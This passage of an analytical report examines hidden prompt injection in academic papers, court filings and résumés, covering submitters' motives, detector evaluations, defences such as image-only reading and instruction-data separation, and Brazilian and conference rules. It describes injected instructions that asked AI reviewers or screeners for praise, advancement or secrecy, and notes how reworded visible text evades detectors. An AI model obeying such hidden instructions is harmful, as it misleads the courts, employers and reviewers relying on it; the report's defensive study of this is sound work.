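Retaliation is therefore a believable motive, but the next paper would probably go to different reviewers, who had done the author no harm. If one of them used a chatbot, the prompt would benefit the author instead of punishing the reviewer, and the paper might take someone else's place at the conference. Experiments also give limited support to the fear of harsh machine reviews. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini rated papers higher than human reviewers did, even without a hidden prompt. An individual review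 can still be harsh, especially if the reviewer asks for criticism.

The author compared the prompt to putting hot sauce in a packed lunch to catch a colleague who steals it, since "nothing happens if no one breaks the rules". But hot sauce doesn't improve the owner's lunch, whereas the prompt is meant to get the author a favourable review. ICML instead compares a hidden request for praise to a bribe, which is misconduct even though the reviewer isn't supposed to take it. This comparison fits the prompt's wording better, because a bribe is also meant to get a favourable review.

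The blog's interviewer asked why the author hadn't used a prompt with no benefit, such as one that made the chatbot refuse the paper or supply a risotto recipe. The author hadn't thought of it at the time and, in hindsight, would choose it to avoid rejection. But the author objected that a reviewer who noticed the odd answer could easily work around the trap. That is a good argument against the recipe, but not against a discreet marker such as an invented citation, which can be hard to notice and doesn't ask for praise. The interviewer suggested such a marker as a more ethical choice.

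### The audit in Connecticut

Matthew Elliott, who hid instructions in a motion to a Connecticut court, also described them as a test. According to the decision quoted by Techdirt, Elliott complained that some of the court's orders contained only the word "DENIED", which raised doubts about whether anyone had reviewed the filings. Elliott claimed to be auditing the court's AI as a dutiful citizen and to have copied part of the instructions into the next filing by mistake.

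A litigant who receives a one-word order can reasonably wonder whether anyone read the motion. But hidden text can't test whether a person read it, because even a careful judge may miss the text. At most it can test whether software processed the document, and for that Elliott needed a result that would reveal the software's involvement.

The hidden text in Elliott's motion was a poor test of whether a machine or a judge was making the decision. It began by telling any AI model to reflect the filing accurately, which would suit someone worried about careless automation, but then demanded agreement with the motion and a reversal of the clerk's refusal. If the court had granted the motion, Elliott would have won without learning whether a machine or a judge had decided it. A denial could have come from a human judge or from a model that ignored the instruction. Lin's objection therefore applies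 here too, because asking for a harmless phrase would have been a better test and would have given Elliott no advantage.

Elliott later defended the audit in an email to 404 Media, arguing that nobody would ever discover the text unless the court used AI, in which case the AI would encounter it, which would confirm that the court used one. But the judge found the text without using AI.

Elliott's claim to have been joking concerns the later messages, and here the text supports Elliott better. They contained a greeting, some nonsense and a link to a SpongeBob video, but no instructions for a model. Elliott told 404 Media that they were "invisible jokes and cultural references", meant partly as reminders that the plaintiff was a human being going through a difficult experience. The judge answered that it "defies logic" to hide jokes in pleadings that make such serious allegations. People do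 behave illogically in lawsuits, so the explanation may be true, but it doesn't apply to the original instructions, which Elliott never described as a joke.

Elliott also told 404 Media that the audit had done some good by starting a wider discussion about AI and the courts. That claim is about the audit's consequences, not the motive for it. Someone who wanted to protest automated justice could have done so in visible text, where the court and the other side would have seen it.

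### Explanations from Brazilian lawyers

eDiscovery Today's *Lawyers Put Prompt Injection* (2026) summarises a joint statement by the two lawyers fined in Parauapebas. They denied trying to influence the court or any official and said there had been a misunderstanding. They said the command was a legitimate attempt to protect their client from the AI.

The lawyers' denial that they were targeting the court is plausible, since the wording fits a defendant's AI better than a judge's. English readers can easily miss this because Zeller's *Brazilian Court Sanctions Lawyers for Prompt Injection in Court Filing* translates the key verb, *contestar*, as "respond". According to the ruling as Zeller quotes it, the judge nevertheless found that the lawyers had intended to affect any AI used by the opposing party or the court.

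The claim of protection is much weaker. A lawyer who feared that software would misread a petition might ask it to summarise the document accurately or not to process it at all. This sentence instead asked for a superficial reply that left the worker's documents unchallenged. It would have protected the worker only by weakening the defence. If the lawyers weren't targeting the court, as they say, they were targeting the defendant.

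The lawyer in the 8 January case at the Supreme Federal Court (STF) denies knowing about the order to deny GPT commands, according to RedeTV!, and so has offered no motive for it. Protection would have been a better explanation for this order.

According to Macia, the lawyer in the STF's earlier case admitted hiding more than 400 words of argument and blamed *angústia*, or anguish. Unlike submitters who cite auditing or protection, the lawyer didn't claim a different purpose for the text. The explanation is believable because it concedes the conduct and because a lawyer distressed about a client's case may well have badly wanted to win it. It is still a plea for leniency, made after the court's staff had found the passage.

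Sagin rejects two other excuses that lawyers might give. He describes the idea that hidden commands are only a technological joke as a myth circulating in the profession, and says that even an "experimental" attempt to deceive a court's or an opponent's AI breaches the duty of good faith.

### Job seekers and sympathetic recruiters

The obvious reason for applicants to hide text is to get an interview. Press accounts often add resentment of automated screening. Fortune (2024) described hidden keywords as part of an effort "to fight back" against employers who demanded endless interviews and used AI to screen applications. It cited a survey in which half of companies already used AI in hiring. Newser's *Frustrated Job Seekers Are Trying to Manipulate AI* (2025) called the tactic "an understandable move". These are journalists' descriptions of applicants' feelings, not surveys of why applicants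 hid text.

An applicant to the Zurich startup Zerolook hid text in a résumé asking for priority because the applicant's livelihood depended on the job. This is a rare statement of motive from before anyone found the hidden text, but it was written to persuade the software, so it isn't neutral testimony either. The stated motive is consistent with the request, and the text doesn't mention testing or punishing the employer.

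The recruiter Deepali Vyas doesn't blame candidates, because employers have built systems that "reward people who know how to talk to machines", according to MATR's *The Invisible Font Résumé Hack Is Breaking AI Job Screeners* (2026), which carries the opening of an article from the business magazine Inc. Vyas was responding to a viral post from a hiring manager who had found hidden instructions to move a candidate forward. One of them told the AI not to mention the message. Frustration may explain why an applicant would try this, but someone protesting against AI screening probably wouldn't ask the AI to keep the protest secret.

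*Resume Screening Was Never Built to Be a Trust Boundary*, an article from the recruitment training company SocialTalent, repeats a description of hiring as a "black box" and argues that candidates will predictably test it. Candidates have reason to be curious, since employers seldom explain a rejection. But asking for a high score is a poor test in hiring, as it is in court. An applicant who gets an interview may have been a good candidate anyway, and one who hears nothing can't tell whether the software ignored the instruction or a recruiter found it.

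Even if the complaint about opaque software is fair, it may not justify the method, since the applicants who lose places to a cheat face the same software. Not all recruiters sympathise, either. Built In warns that they disapprove of people who try to game the system, and the recruiting consultant Mike Peditto told it that tricking an AI into recommending an interview doesn't oblige him to offer one.

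### Senders who may not have known

Some submitters may have had no motive, because they may have downloaded a template for its layout without knowing it contained hidden text. Chen told Kingery that the hireEZ researchers do not ascribe malicious intent to the applicants, since some may have used such templates. Chen also described free templates for generating hidden prompts, and TikTok and YouTube videos that teach the technique. Applicants who follow those videos know they are hiding a prompt.

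No one has published an estimate of how many applicants fall into each group. The résumés in the study had no identifying details, and the researchers didn't interview the people who sent them. If résumés from unrelated applicants contained the same irrelevant skills, that would suggest a shared template. Requirements copied from the job advertisement would suggest that someone had tailored the file, though that person might be a recruiter or a résumé service rather than the applicant.

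The same uncertainty arises when several people are behind a document. The anonymous computer scientist added the prompt without consulting the paper's co-authors, who accepted it only after the rejection. In both Parauapebas and the first STF case, the client apparently had no part in the hidden text. Law firms also reuse documents, and Sagin advises them to take extra care with templates. A lawyer who denies knowing about hidden text could therefore be telling the truth, but the denial is also convenient and hard to check without the file's editing history.

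The researchers who copied a stock prompt into their papers may not have understood what was wrong with doing so, but whoever pasted it in knew it was there.

### Pranks, protest and flooded mailboxes

The clearest cases of harmless intent come from people who put absurd instructions in their LinkedIn profiles. Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, asked any LLM reading his profile to include a flan recipe in its message. He posted screenshots of a recruiter's email that contained a job opportunity and the recipe. According to NDTV, he wrote, "I didn't think this would actually work." The Daily Dot reports that when a LinkedIn user asked whether the post was satire, Mattis said it wasn't and that the recruiter had admitted it.

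In May 2026 a software developer known as tmuxvim hid instructions in a LinkedIn bio that made automated recruiters write in mock Old English and address the developer as "My Lord". Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio* presents the motive as a mixture of amusement and a wish to strike back at recruitment spam.

In these cases the text fits the motive, because a recipe or a silly title gives the sender no advantage over anyone else and exposes the automation as soon as the message arrives. Neither sender was threatened with a penalty, so they had no need to invent an excuse, though a funny post does bring attention. But the evidence is weak, because both stories rest on the senders' own social media posts. The outlets repeat them, and there is no sign that anyone examined the recruiters' systems.

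These profiles also differ from ordinary submissions because the recruiters' software collected the text and neither person was asking for a job. Mattis thought the recruiter had probably obtained his email address elsewhere. An applicant who ran the same test in a cover letter would risk annoying the employer, which may be why the known examples come from people who were tired of recruiters rather than people looking for work.

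Political protest is even harder to document. In February 2025 Elon Musk, then an adviser to President Trump, ordered US federal employees to send an email with about five bullet points on what they had done that week. Opponents responded by spamming the mailbox, according to Thalen, a reporter for the Daily Dot, but there appears to be no documented case of hidden instructions in the replies. Spamming depends on volume and wastes the time of any reader, human or machine, while prompt injection can work with a single message, but only if a model treats part of it as an instruction. A protester could combine the two by putting instructions in thousands of emails.

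There also seems to be no published case of someone admitting that they used hidden instructions to sabotage a government form or mailbox. The closest examples in other documents are the instruction to deny GPT commands in the STF petition and a thesis in which Murray found text apparently designed to wreck any AI summary. Both writers may have been hostile to AI, but they may equally have wanted people to read the documents themselves. Murray inferred the thesis writer's aim from the wording alone.

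## Tests of methods for finding and neutralising hidden text

An organisation can search submissions for hidden text or set up its software so that such text does little harm. Researchers have tested several detectors on real documents, but they have tested preventive measures less thoroughly and mostly with attacks they wrote themselves.

### The two hireEZ detectors

Zhang and colleagues built two detectors for PDF résumés. In the first, which produced their 1% estimate, ordinary code checks each piece of text for signs that a person couldn't see it, such as tiny letters or letters in nearly the same colour as the background. An LLM then receives only the suspicious passages and judges whether each is an attempt to manipulate screening or an accident.

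The second detector examines the whole document. Software makes an image of every page and separately extracts the text layer. A model that can process images then compares the two, lists any text missing from the images, and judges whether someone hid it deliberately. This detector can in principle catch hiding methods that no existing rule covers. But it can miss details in long documents, and it sometimes reports visible text as hidden.

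The first detector takes an average of 1.35 seconds and costs $0.0001 per résumé. The second takes 24.8 seconds and costs $0.0134, because it sends the full text and every page image to a model. For 200,000 résumés, the first would cost $20 and take 75 hours, while the second would cost $2,680 and take 1,380 hours. An employer with 1,000 applications would pay only about $13 to use the second detector, so the price is unlikely to deter it. The processing time of nearly seven hours might, unless the software checks several résumés at once.

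### How reviewers estimated precision

Precision is the share of flagged documents that contain what the detector looks for. To estimate it, the researchers ran both detectors on the same 62,029 résumés and checked a sample of the flags by hand. They confirmed a flag if the passage was in the file, a reader would have trouble seeing it, and it looked like a deliberate attempt to influence screening.

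| Flagged by | Résumés | Reviewed | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both detectors | 517 | 100 | 100 |
| First detector only | 276 | 100 | 60 |
| Second detector only | 85 | 85 | 41 |

The groups differ in size, so each must be weighted by its number of flags. For the first detector, all 517 shared flags and 60% of the other 276 give about 683 genuine cases out of 793 flags, a precision of 86.1%. For the second, the 517 shared flags and 41 of the other 85 give 558 genuine cases out of 602 flags, a precision of 92.7%.

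Sampling error has little effect on the first detector's estimated precision, which would be 83% if the true rate in the second group were 50% instead of 60%, and 90% if it were 70%. The judgment of intent is less certain, because the reviewers knew that a detector had flagged each passage and had only the document to go on. For example, a list of programming languages in white text looks the same whether the applicant typed it or downloaded it with a template.

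An operator can also use these figures to decide how to combine the detectors. Together they found an estimated 724 genuine cases. Acting only when both agree would have produced no false accusations in the sample, but it would have missed 207 of the 724, or 29%. Acting when either one flags a résumé would have caught them all, along with about 154 honest résumés. The stricter rule suits an employer who plans to confront applicants, while the looser one suits an employer who only wants to remove hidden text before scoring. The stricter rule also saves time, because the slow detector needs to check only the résumés that the fast one has flagged.

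### Why general-purpose detectors did badly

Companies and researchers had already built detectors for prompt injection in any kind of text. Zhang and colleagues tested three of them on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. PromptGuard, from Meta, is a small model trained on examples of attacks. PromptArmor asks a reasoning model whether someone has tampered with the text. DataSentinel uses a model trained to be especially sensitive to injected instructions, and flags text that the model reacts to.

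The paper gives each detector's recall, the share of manipulated résumés that it catches, and its precision, the share of flagged résumés that are manipulated. Dividing the number caught by the precision gives the approximate number of résumés flagged. DataSentinel, for example, caught 87 of the 100 manipulated résumés with a precision of 0.9%, so it flagged roughly 9,700 résumés in total (87 / 0.009).

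| Detector | Résumés flagged | Manipulated résumés caught (of 100) | Honest résumés flagged (of 9,900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DataSentinel | about 9,700 | 87 | about 9,600 |
| PromptArmor | about 12 | 7 | about 5 |
| PromptGuard | about 11 | 5 | about 6 |

DataSentinel did worse than a rule that flags every résumé, which would have a precision of 1% because one résumé in 100 was manipulated. DataSentinel flagged about 97% of the honest résumés and only 87% of the manipulated ones, so a flag was very weak evidence that a résumé was honest.

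PromptArmor and PromptGuard failed in the opposite way. They look for instructions to a model, and most hidden text in résumés contains none. A hidden list of skills such as "Python, Java, SQL" reads the same as a visible one. It is suspicious only because a reader can't see it, and software loses that information when it extracts the text. If the 100 manipulated résumés had the same mix of hidden text as the rest of the collection, only about ten contained an instruction. PromptArmor's seven detections may therefore include most of the cases it was designed to catch.

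The comparison favours the hireEZ detectors because the researchers chose the 100 manipulated résumés from those that both of their own detectors had flagged. It shows that general detectors miss cases that the hireEZ detectors find, but it can't show whether general detectors find cases that the hireEZ detectors miss.

Text-only detectors can miss hidden instructions too. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, a third of them with a hidden instruction. PromptGuard, which was given the extracted text, caught only about a quarter of the 973 manipulated files in the test set.

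### Detectors tested on papers and generated files

Thienpreecha and Subramanian also trained a detector that uses both the extracted text and the structure of the PDF, such as where and how the file places each piece of text. It caught 971 of the 973 manipulated files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones.

Half of the harmless files were lookalikes, made from the same base documents as the manipulated files to check that the detector was not just recognising traces of the editing. Its accuracy on these pairs was 95.9%, which implies about 80 errors. Nearly all of the 78 false alarms must therefore have come from the 973 lookalikes rather than the ordinary files, so the detector wrongly flagged about 8% of the lookalikes. Its performance on real submissions would depend on how many harmless documents have similar oddities, which can't be measured from a generated collection.

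Two results from the same study are reasons for caution about such tests. A simple word-counting model got a perfect score, but partly by recognising marker words that the generator had left in the manipulated files. When the main detector was tested on one type of attack that was missing from its training, it rated the manipulated file as more suspicious than the harmless version in only 42% of pairs, slightly worse than chance.

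Murray's detector, built for any structured document, first looks for passages that resemble stock instructions. It then runs character recognition on that part of the page to check whether the words are visible. It found the hidden prompt in all 113 real documents that had one, including 65 CVs, and did not flag six documents whose prompts were visible.

The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems, because Murray found most of these documents by searching the web for phrases much like the ones the detector uses. Prompts with unusual wording therefore had little chance of being in the test. The detector would miss a hidden list of skills, because its first step would not flag it. It took an average of 68 seconds per conference paper on a laptop, even though it runs character recognition only on suspicious passages.

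### Innocent hidden text and false accusations

Many honest documents contain text that a reader can't see. Zhang and colleagues found watermark fragments and decorative lettering, and unusual headers and footers also set off their first detector. In a searchable scan, the visible page is a photograph, and the scanning software stores the recognised words in an invisible layer so that people can search and copy them. A rule that treats all invisible text as cheating would wrongly flag every such file.

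Detectors also flag visible text by mistake. Most of Murray's three false alarms on conference papers occurred because character recognition misread letters from outside the English alphabet. Applicants whose name or university contains such letters could face a higher risk of a false flag, although nobody has measured this.

The first hireEZ detector flagged 2,030 résumés, and its estimated precision implies that about 280 of them contained no deliberate manipulation. An employer who rejected every flagged applicant would have rejected those people because of a design choice or a conversion error. The applicants would probably never learn why, and could make the same mistake in every later application.

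*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026), which proposes a defence for résumé screening, argues that these errors are likely to affect some applicants more than others, because unusual formatting depends on the tools and templates an applicant can get. Barach recommends sending flagged résumés to a person, with the evidence attached, and never rejecting them automatically. The hireEZ detectors make this practical because they return the suspicious passage. A reviewer can dismiss a watermark in seconds. A template with someone else's skills in it is harder to recognise, but an employer can ask for a clean copy or score only the visible text.

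### Reading only the visible page

An operator can avoid much of the problem by giving the model what a human reader would see. The software turns each page into an image and passes on only that image, or the words that character recognition finds in it. Uploading the PDF isn't enough, because the main model providers give the model the file's extracted text along with the page images.

Keuper's test of Google's Gemini service provides some evidence that working from page images neutralises hidden text. Gemini missed the hidden text, apparently because it worked from such images. No published test appears to have measured how many ordinary errors a screening system would make if it worked only from images.

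Software can also read faint text better than people can. Murray found that a common character-recognition program could read almost-white letters on a white page. To bring the program closer to human eyesight, Murray had to blur low-contrast areas. An image-only system needs a similar adjustment, or some hidden text will remain after the conversion.

Working from images has another advantage over searching for hidden passages. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) points out that the text a model receives can differ from the page, as in *PDF Mirage*, even when a document contains no hidden passage. A detector that looks only for invisible letters would find nothing wrong with such a file.

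### Removing hidden text and keeping a record

Courts can't simply delete hidden text they find, because it may be evidence of misconduct. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of the country's courts, addressed this in its technical recommendations, *Nota Técnica n. 2635739 de 09 de junho de 2026* (2026). They advise courts to divide each filing into ordinary visible text, which the AI uses for its summary or search, and suspicious text, which the system keeps separate.

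The system should then store the suspicious passage with its page, its source document and the technical reason for removing it, so that a person can review the decision. The CNJ also wants the discovery noted in the case file, where both parties and the judge can see it. Such a note would have mattered in the first Supreme Federal Court case, where the hidden text contained legal arguments.

To make this division, the software has to record the size, colour, contrast and position of the text when it opens the file. The software can't reconstruct these details once a court has converted the filing to plain text. The CNJ would prefer a separate system to prepare documents before any generative AI receives them.

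The technical note by CIJMG, the intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais state courts, suggests automatic filters that remove hidden text, file metadata and suspicious formatting. This is simpler, but filters that keep no record would destroy the evidence. Removing all invisible text would also remove the text layer from searchable scans, so the system would need to run character recognition on them again.

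By August 2026, the Superior Court of Justice was using computers it had bought for AI work to analyse prompt injection, according to the minutes of its technology committee, *Reunião da Comissão de Tecnologia da Informação, Inteligência Artificial e Segurança Cibernética* (2026). Neither the court nor the developers of Galileu, the tool from the Parauapebas case, appear to have published error rates.

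### Separating instructions from data

Operators can also mark the submitted text as material to assess and tell the model not to follow any instructions in it. Barach's version places the résumé between two markers, removes any copies of those markers from the résumé so that an applicant can't close the section early, and states in the operator's instructions that the contents are untrusted. This adds about 55 tokens to each prompt.

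Barach compared separation with filtering on 72 manipulated résumés, half of them reworded to get past the filter. All 72 attacks succeeded with no defence, 12 succeeded with every filter switched on but no separation, and none succeeded with separation alone.

The last result provides almost no evidence about real models. Barach used a short program in place of an LLM and wrote it to obey instructions outside the marked section and ignore those inside, so separation could not fail. Barach acknowledges this and expects a real model to respect the markers only partially, but still concludes that separation matters more than filtering. That conclusion also depends on the rule written into the program. Ye and colleagues' finding that models recognise a passage's source more by its style than by its tag is a reason to doubt the conclusion.

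Training can strengthen the separation. In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 examples from a general collection of chats, inserted an unrelated instruction into the material of each, and trained a model to point out that instruction instead of obeying it. They then tested the model on LinkedIn profiles containing attacks they had added. The attacks' success rate fell by 15.4%, but false rejections of candidates rose by 10.4%. In their review of other defences, Zhang and colleagues report that such training can make a model less useful at its normal work and may still fail against a determined attacker.

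Even perfect separation would not stop hidden skills, because a model that treats the whole résumé as data will still count them.

### Defensive prompts

The simplest measure is a sentence that warns the model about manipulation. Mu and colleagues told models to classify any candidate who tried to cheat the system as not a match. In their main comparison, this instruction reduced the success of attacks by 10.1% and increased false rejections by 12.5%. Combining it with the special training reduced the success of attacks by 26.3%.

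If these figures are percentage points, the sentence does more harm than good at realistic rates of cheating. In a pool of 10,000 applicants with 100 manipulated résumés, it would stop about ten attacks and could make the model reject more than 1,200 additional honest applicants. Some of this harm probably comes from the instruction to punish suspected cheats. An instruction to ignore suspicious text and assess the rest might harm honest applicants less, but the experiment did not test one.

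The effect also varied greatly between models. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini set to minimal reasoning, the defensive sentence cut the attacks' average success rate from about 95% to 32%. With the same model set to reason at length, it cut the rate from 21% to 13%. Longer reasoning alone therefore protected this model better than the defensive sentence alone. Both versions are now old, so an operator would need to repeat the comparison on a current model.

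Brazilian courts have adopted much longer warnings. In July 2026 the intelligence centre of Acre's state courts (CIJAC) endorsed an 11-point prompt from a federal regional court, reprinted in its *Adesão à Nota Técnica CIJMG nº 19/2026* (2026). Judges and staff paste the prompt in at the start of a session. It tells the model to take orders only from the user's own messages, search filings for signs of manipulation, and grade what it finds. If the problem is serious, the model must withhold its draft until the user tells it to continue. According to the protocol, its effectiveness varies between models and a person must still check the result, but it includes no test results.

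If the software has already reduced the filing to plain text, such a prompt has the same limitation as an audit of the national repository. It may catch an order addressed to an AI, but not a hidden legal argument.

CIJMG's own sample prompt creates a different risk because it instructs the model to report any injection and then draft a section imposing the maximum fine on the party responsible. Yet the same note forbids judges to let AI weigh facts or decide the merits of a case. If the model mistakes an innocent passage for an attack, the judge will receive a draft that wrongly accuses a party and imposes the maximum fine.

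### A second model as a checker

CIJMG also proposes "auditor" AIs that check the first model's output for manipulation, bias or invented facts. A second model can help, but if it reads the submission, it may also be vulnerable to hidden text. Some senders have already tried using hidden text against automated abuse and spam filters.

The hireEZ tests suggest that a checker's results depend heavily on its input. PromptArmor gave a reasoning model the text of whole résumés and found 7 of the 100 manipulated ones. The first hireEZ detector also uses a language model, but gives it only passages that ordinary code has already found to be nearly invisible, which makes the model's task much easier. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the hireEZ detectors were used to help choose the test cases.

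Barach counts an attack as successful only if it changes the result compared with the same résumé without the added text. An employer could make the same comparison by scoring flagged applications with and without the hidden passage. It would have to score each version several times, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. This would show whether hidden text had affected real rankings, which none of the detection studies measured.

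### Limits on what the AI may decide or do

If hidden text gets through, its effect depends on what the system allows the model to produce. The CNJ recommends fixed output formats. A summarising tool, for example, would fill in fields for the main facts, requests, legal grounds and disputed points, with a page reference for each. A filter outside the model could block phrases that belong in a judgment, such as "julgo procedente" ("I rule in favour"), when the tool's only job is to summarise.

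These filters work well against output that an operator can define in advance, such as passwords, confidential data or a ruling from a tool that should only summarise. The CNJ calls them necessary but insufficient, because a summary can look impartial and still leave out one side's best argument. The page references help a reader check what the summary includes, but they don't point to what it omits.

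How a system groups documents also matters. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) includes a résumé-screening assistant among its ten case studies and lists "map-reduce" as one suitable design for it. In this design, the model processes each document separately and the system then combines the restricted results. A hidden instruction in one résumé then can't tell the model to mark down the others, as it could in Baxi and colleagues' experiment, where all ten résumés shared a prompt. It can still raise its own applicant's score and so push the others down the ranking.

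For a support desk, the most valuable limits are those on the AI system's actions, such as opening customer records. Zhang and colleagues point out that such limits offer little protection in résumé screening, where the attack needs no forbidden action. The attacker only wants to change the score that the model is supposed to produce.

### Human review

CIJMG relies heavily on people to read everything the AI writes critically, and expects this to neutralise any injection that gets past the filters. The CNJ is more cautious and warns that review can become a formality when there are many cases. Wilson and colleagues' experiment with biased recommendations supports the CNJ's view.

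A reviewer given only a finished summary has to read the whole filing to find what is missing, which removes most of the reason for using AI. The CNJ therefore wants the system to show reviewers the sources of each statement, the suspicious passages and any uncertainty, and wants courts to train staff to recognise manipulated output. It also recommends regularly testing systems with filings that contain planted attacks, and warns that overly brief tests can create a false sense of security. These filings could also test the reviewers, if the court did not tell them which filings were planted.

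### What stays exposed

All the detectors in these studies rely on either a difference between what people see and what software reads or wording that resembles a known attack. They can therefore miss instructions that are visible and naturally worded. Barach's detector missed 4 of 72 manipulated résumés, and in all four the instruction was visible and had been reworded.

Barach argues that this puts applicants in a dilemma, because a visible order to the screening software would embarrass them in front of a recruiter. The argument holds for crude commands, provided somebody opens the file, but not for ordinary self-promotion. In Baxi and colleagues' experiment, a sentence of plain praise was enough to raise a résumé. An applicant could print such a sentence at the top of the page without breaking any rule, and a recruiter would probably skim past it.

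Methods for finding hidden text also miss lies in visible text. If an applicant with two years of experience openly claims ten, the page and the text layer match, and the model is right to treat the claim as part of the résumé. An employer can catch the lie only by checking with someone other than the applicant, such as a former employer. The same claim is easier to detect if it is hidden in white text, because the file itself then contains evidence that something is wrong.

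## Rules, penalties and the evidence on deterrence

An organisation that finds hidden text has to decide what the sender did wrong and what to do about it. Courts apply existing law, conferences write their own rules, and employers usually just reject the applicant.

### How Brazilian courts classify hidden text

The intelligence centre of the Minas Gerais courts, CIJMG, issued its guidance for judges on 5 May 2026, a week before the ruling in Parauapebas. The centre distinguishes prompt injection from the more familiar problem of filings that cite cases an AI has invented. A lawyer who cites invented cases has usually failed to check them, whereas the centre considers hiding a command to be always deliberate.

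The guidance describes three possible offences. The mildest is bad-faith litigation, which includes altering the truth of the facts and using a lawsuit for an illegal aim. CIJMG argues that a hidden command alters the truth because it corrupts the information that the court's software processes. That argument is strained for a bare command, which asserts no facts, but the illegal aim is easier to see.

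A more serious classification is an offence against the dignity of justice, which CIJMG compares to contempt of court in common-law countries. It concerns harm to the court's authority as well as to the opponent. Alexandre de Moraes used it in the 8 January case at the Supreme Federal Court. According to *Moraes multa em R$ 5 mil advogado que tentou burlar sistema* (Pontes, 2026), he applied it both to hidden commands meant to influence decisions and to those meant to get around generative AI. A lawyer who only wants to stop a court's AI from processing a document could therefore commit the offence.

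The most serious possibility is the crime of procedural fraud, which means artificially changing the state of a place, thing or person during a case in order to mislead a judge or an expert. CIJMG says that hidden prompts could in theory qualify, but the definition doesn't fit them well. A lawyer who writes a petition with hidden text creates a new document rather than altering an existing one. The text must also be intended to mislead a judge or an expert, so the crime may not cover a sentence meant for the opponent's software, as the one in Parauapebas probably was.

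A bill in the Brazilian Senate could close this gap. According to its summary, *Projeto de Lei n° 2991, de 2026* (Senado Federal, 2026) would make it a crime to fraudulently manipulate an AI system, unless the conduct is already a more serious crime. The summary doesn't limit the crime to attempts to mislead a judge. Senator Eduardo Girão introduced the bill on 10 June 2026, and it was then awaiting referral.

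A judge has to warn a party before imposing a fine for an offence against the dignity of justice, and CIJMG suggests doing so in an order that asks whether the petition contains a hidden prompt and sets out the possible penalties. A lawyer who didn't know about the text can then investigate, while one who lies commits a further deception that is easier to prove. The court loses nothing by asking, because it already has the file. CIJMG's own sample prompt for judges conflicts with this advice, since it tells the AI to draft the maximum fine as soon as it detects an injection.

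### What is binding

CIJMG's guidance is advisory, so other courts can choose whether to follow it. In July, the state court of Acre's own centre took up the guidance for discussion and possible adoption (TJAC, 2026).

On 9 June 2026 the National Council of Justice (CNJ) unanimously approved a technical note supporting Proseg-IA, a programme to protect the judiciary's AI systems from deliberate manipulation, according to the judgment published as CNJ's *Nota Técnica* (2026). The programme includes a national survey of vulnerabilities, a protocol for testing systems by attacking them, security requirements for contracts, and a procedure for responding to incidents.

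The CNJ wants to keep the results in Sinapses, its existing register of court AI systems. Each entry would show, for example, whether a system processes documents from outsiders and which attack tests it has undergone. Courts would start with their most exposed systems. The CNJ warns that demanding everything at once could lead courts to comply only on paper.

The note recommends these measures but does not impose them, and it leaves room for formal rules later. It is based on CNJ's *Resolução nº 615 de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), which binds the courts. According to CIJMG, that resolution requires effective human supervision, transparency, security and audit trails.

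In its note, the CNJ sets no penalty for hiding text. It asks courts to record the discovery in the case file and leaves any sanction to the judge. Lawyers in Brazil are therefore bound mainly by general duties of honesty that predate LLMs, as Matthew Elliott was in Connecticut.

Higher courts have only begun to review how judges apply those duties. PB Agora's *Caso inédito* (2026) reports that an appeal judge in Paraíba, Onaldo Queiroga, refused to suspend the fines of R$32,800 in the Sousa case. He was deciding an urgent request, so the refusal doesn't settle whether the fines were lawful.

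### Conferences and publishers

In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced in July 2025, ICML classified hidden prompts intended to get a favourable review from an LLM as "scientific misconduct". ICML had banned its reviewers from using LLMs to write reviews that year, but it did not accept the ban as an excuse for hiding such prompts. It compared hiding one to offering a reviewer a bribe, which is misconduct even though reviewers aren't supposed to take bribes. ICML made an exception for prompts intended to detect whether reviewers use LLMs.

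ICML's 2026 ethics policy is broader. It forbids "any attempts at prompt injection", defined as inserting specially crafted text to manipulate LLMs, and gives seeking a favourable review only as an example. It doesn't repeat the exception for detection. An author who hides a harmless marker to expose a reviewer's use of AI could therefore break the rule, although ICML's organisers used the same technique. Authors would benefit from an explicit statement on whether such markers are allowed, because the possible penalty is severe.

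ICML may desk-reject every submission by an author involved in prompt injection, even if some co-authors did not know about it. It also collects the names of people who break its ethics rules and may share them with other conferences, journals or organisations on request. An author can submit a rejected paper elsewhere, but the new venue could learn of the misconduct.

NeurIPS also forbids authors to hide prompts. Taylor & Francis retracted an article with hidden instructions for breaching its editorial policies, so a publisher can act without a specific rule on prompt injection. Retraction is a heavier penalty than rejection during review because it comes after publication and stays on the author's record. Preprint archives have less influence because they don't judge a paper's merit. For example, a month after Lin's searches, arXiv still hosted nearly all the papers Lin had identified.

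### What employers do

Employers have no shared rules on applicants who hide text. Mike Peditto, the recruiting consultant, told Built In that the recruiters he had talked to almost always eliminate these candidates, and that the candidates usually aren't qualified. But his account is informal, and the British recruiter Louis Taylor said that some managers admire the trick.

Employment lawyers focus on how employers can protect themselves. *AI Prompt Injections*, advice from the US law firm Mintz, recommends checking documents for hidden content, keeping people involved in decisions, and asking software vendors what defences they have. It also tells employers to test their screening tools and keep records in case someone challenges a hiring decision. An applicant wrongly accused of hiding instructions could bring such a challenge, so it would make sense to keep the flagged passage along with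 the original file.

Ohio Employer Law Blog's *If you don’t know about prompt injection yet, you need to* advises employers who discover a hidden instruction to stop the affected process, preserve the evidence and logs, and find out what the AI disclosed, changed or recommended. It then recommends bringing in security, human resources, privacy and legal staff. These steps are sensible if the AI can open company records, but probably excessive if it only scores résumés.

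The blog also discusses this problem among current employees. Someone could hide instructions in a workplace complaint for an AI to describe the allegations as credible, or submit a document with instructions to ignore contradictory evidence. These cases need more care than a rejected job application because, if the organisation makes a mistake, someone could lose their job or real misconduct could go unnoticed.

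Neither source cites a law or ruling on hidden text in a job application. Mintz uses the Brazilian petition as its example of a sanction, which suggests its lawyers had no closer precedent. A US employer generally doesn't need a precedent to reject an applicant it considers dishonest. The legal position would matter more if an employer wanted to recover money, dismiss someone it had already hired, or report the applicant to the police.

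### When the recipient has also done something wrong

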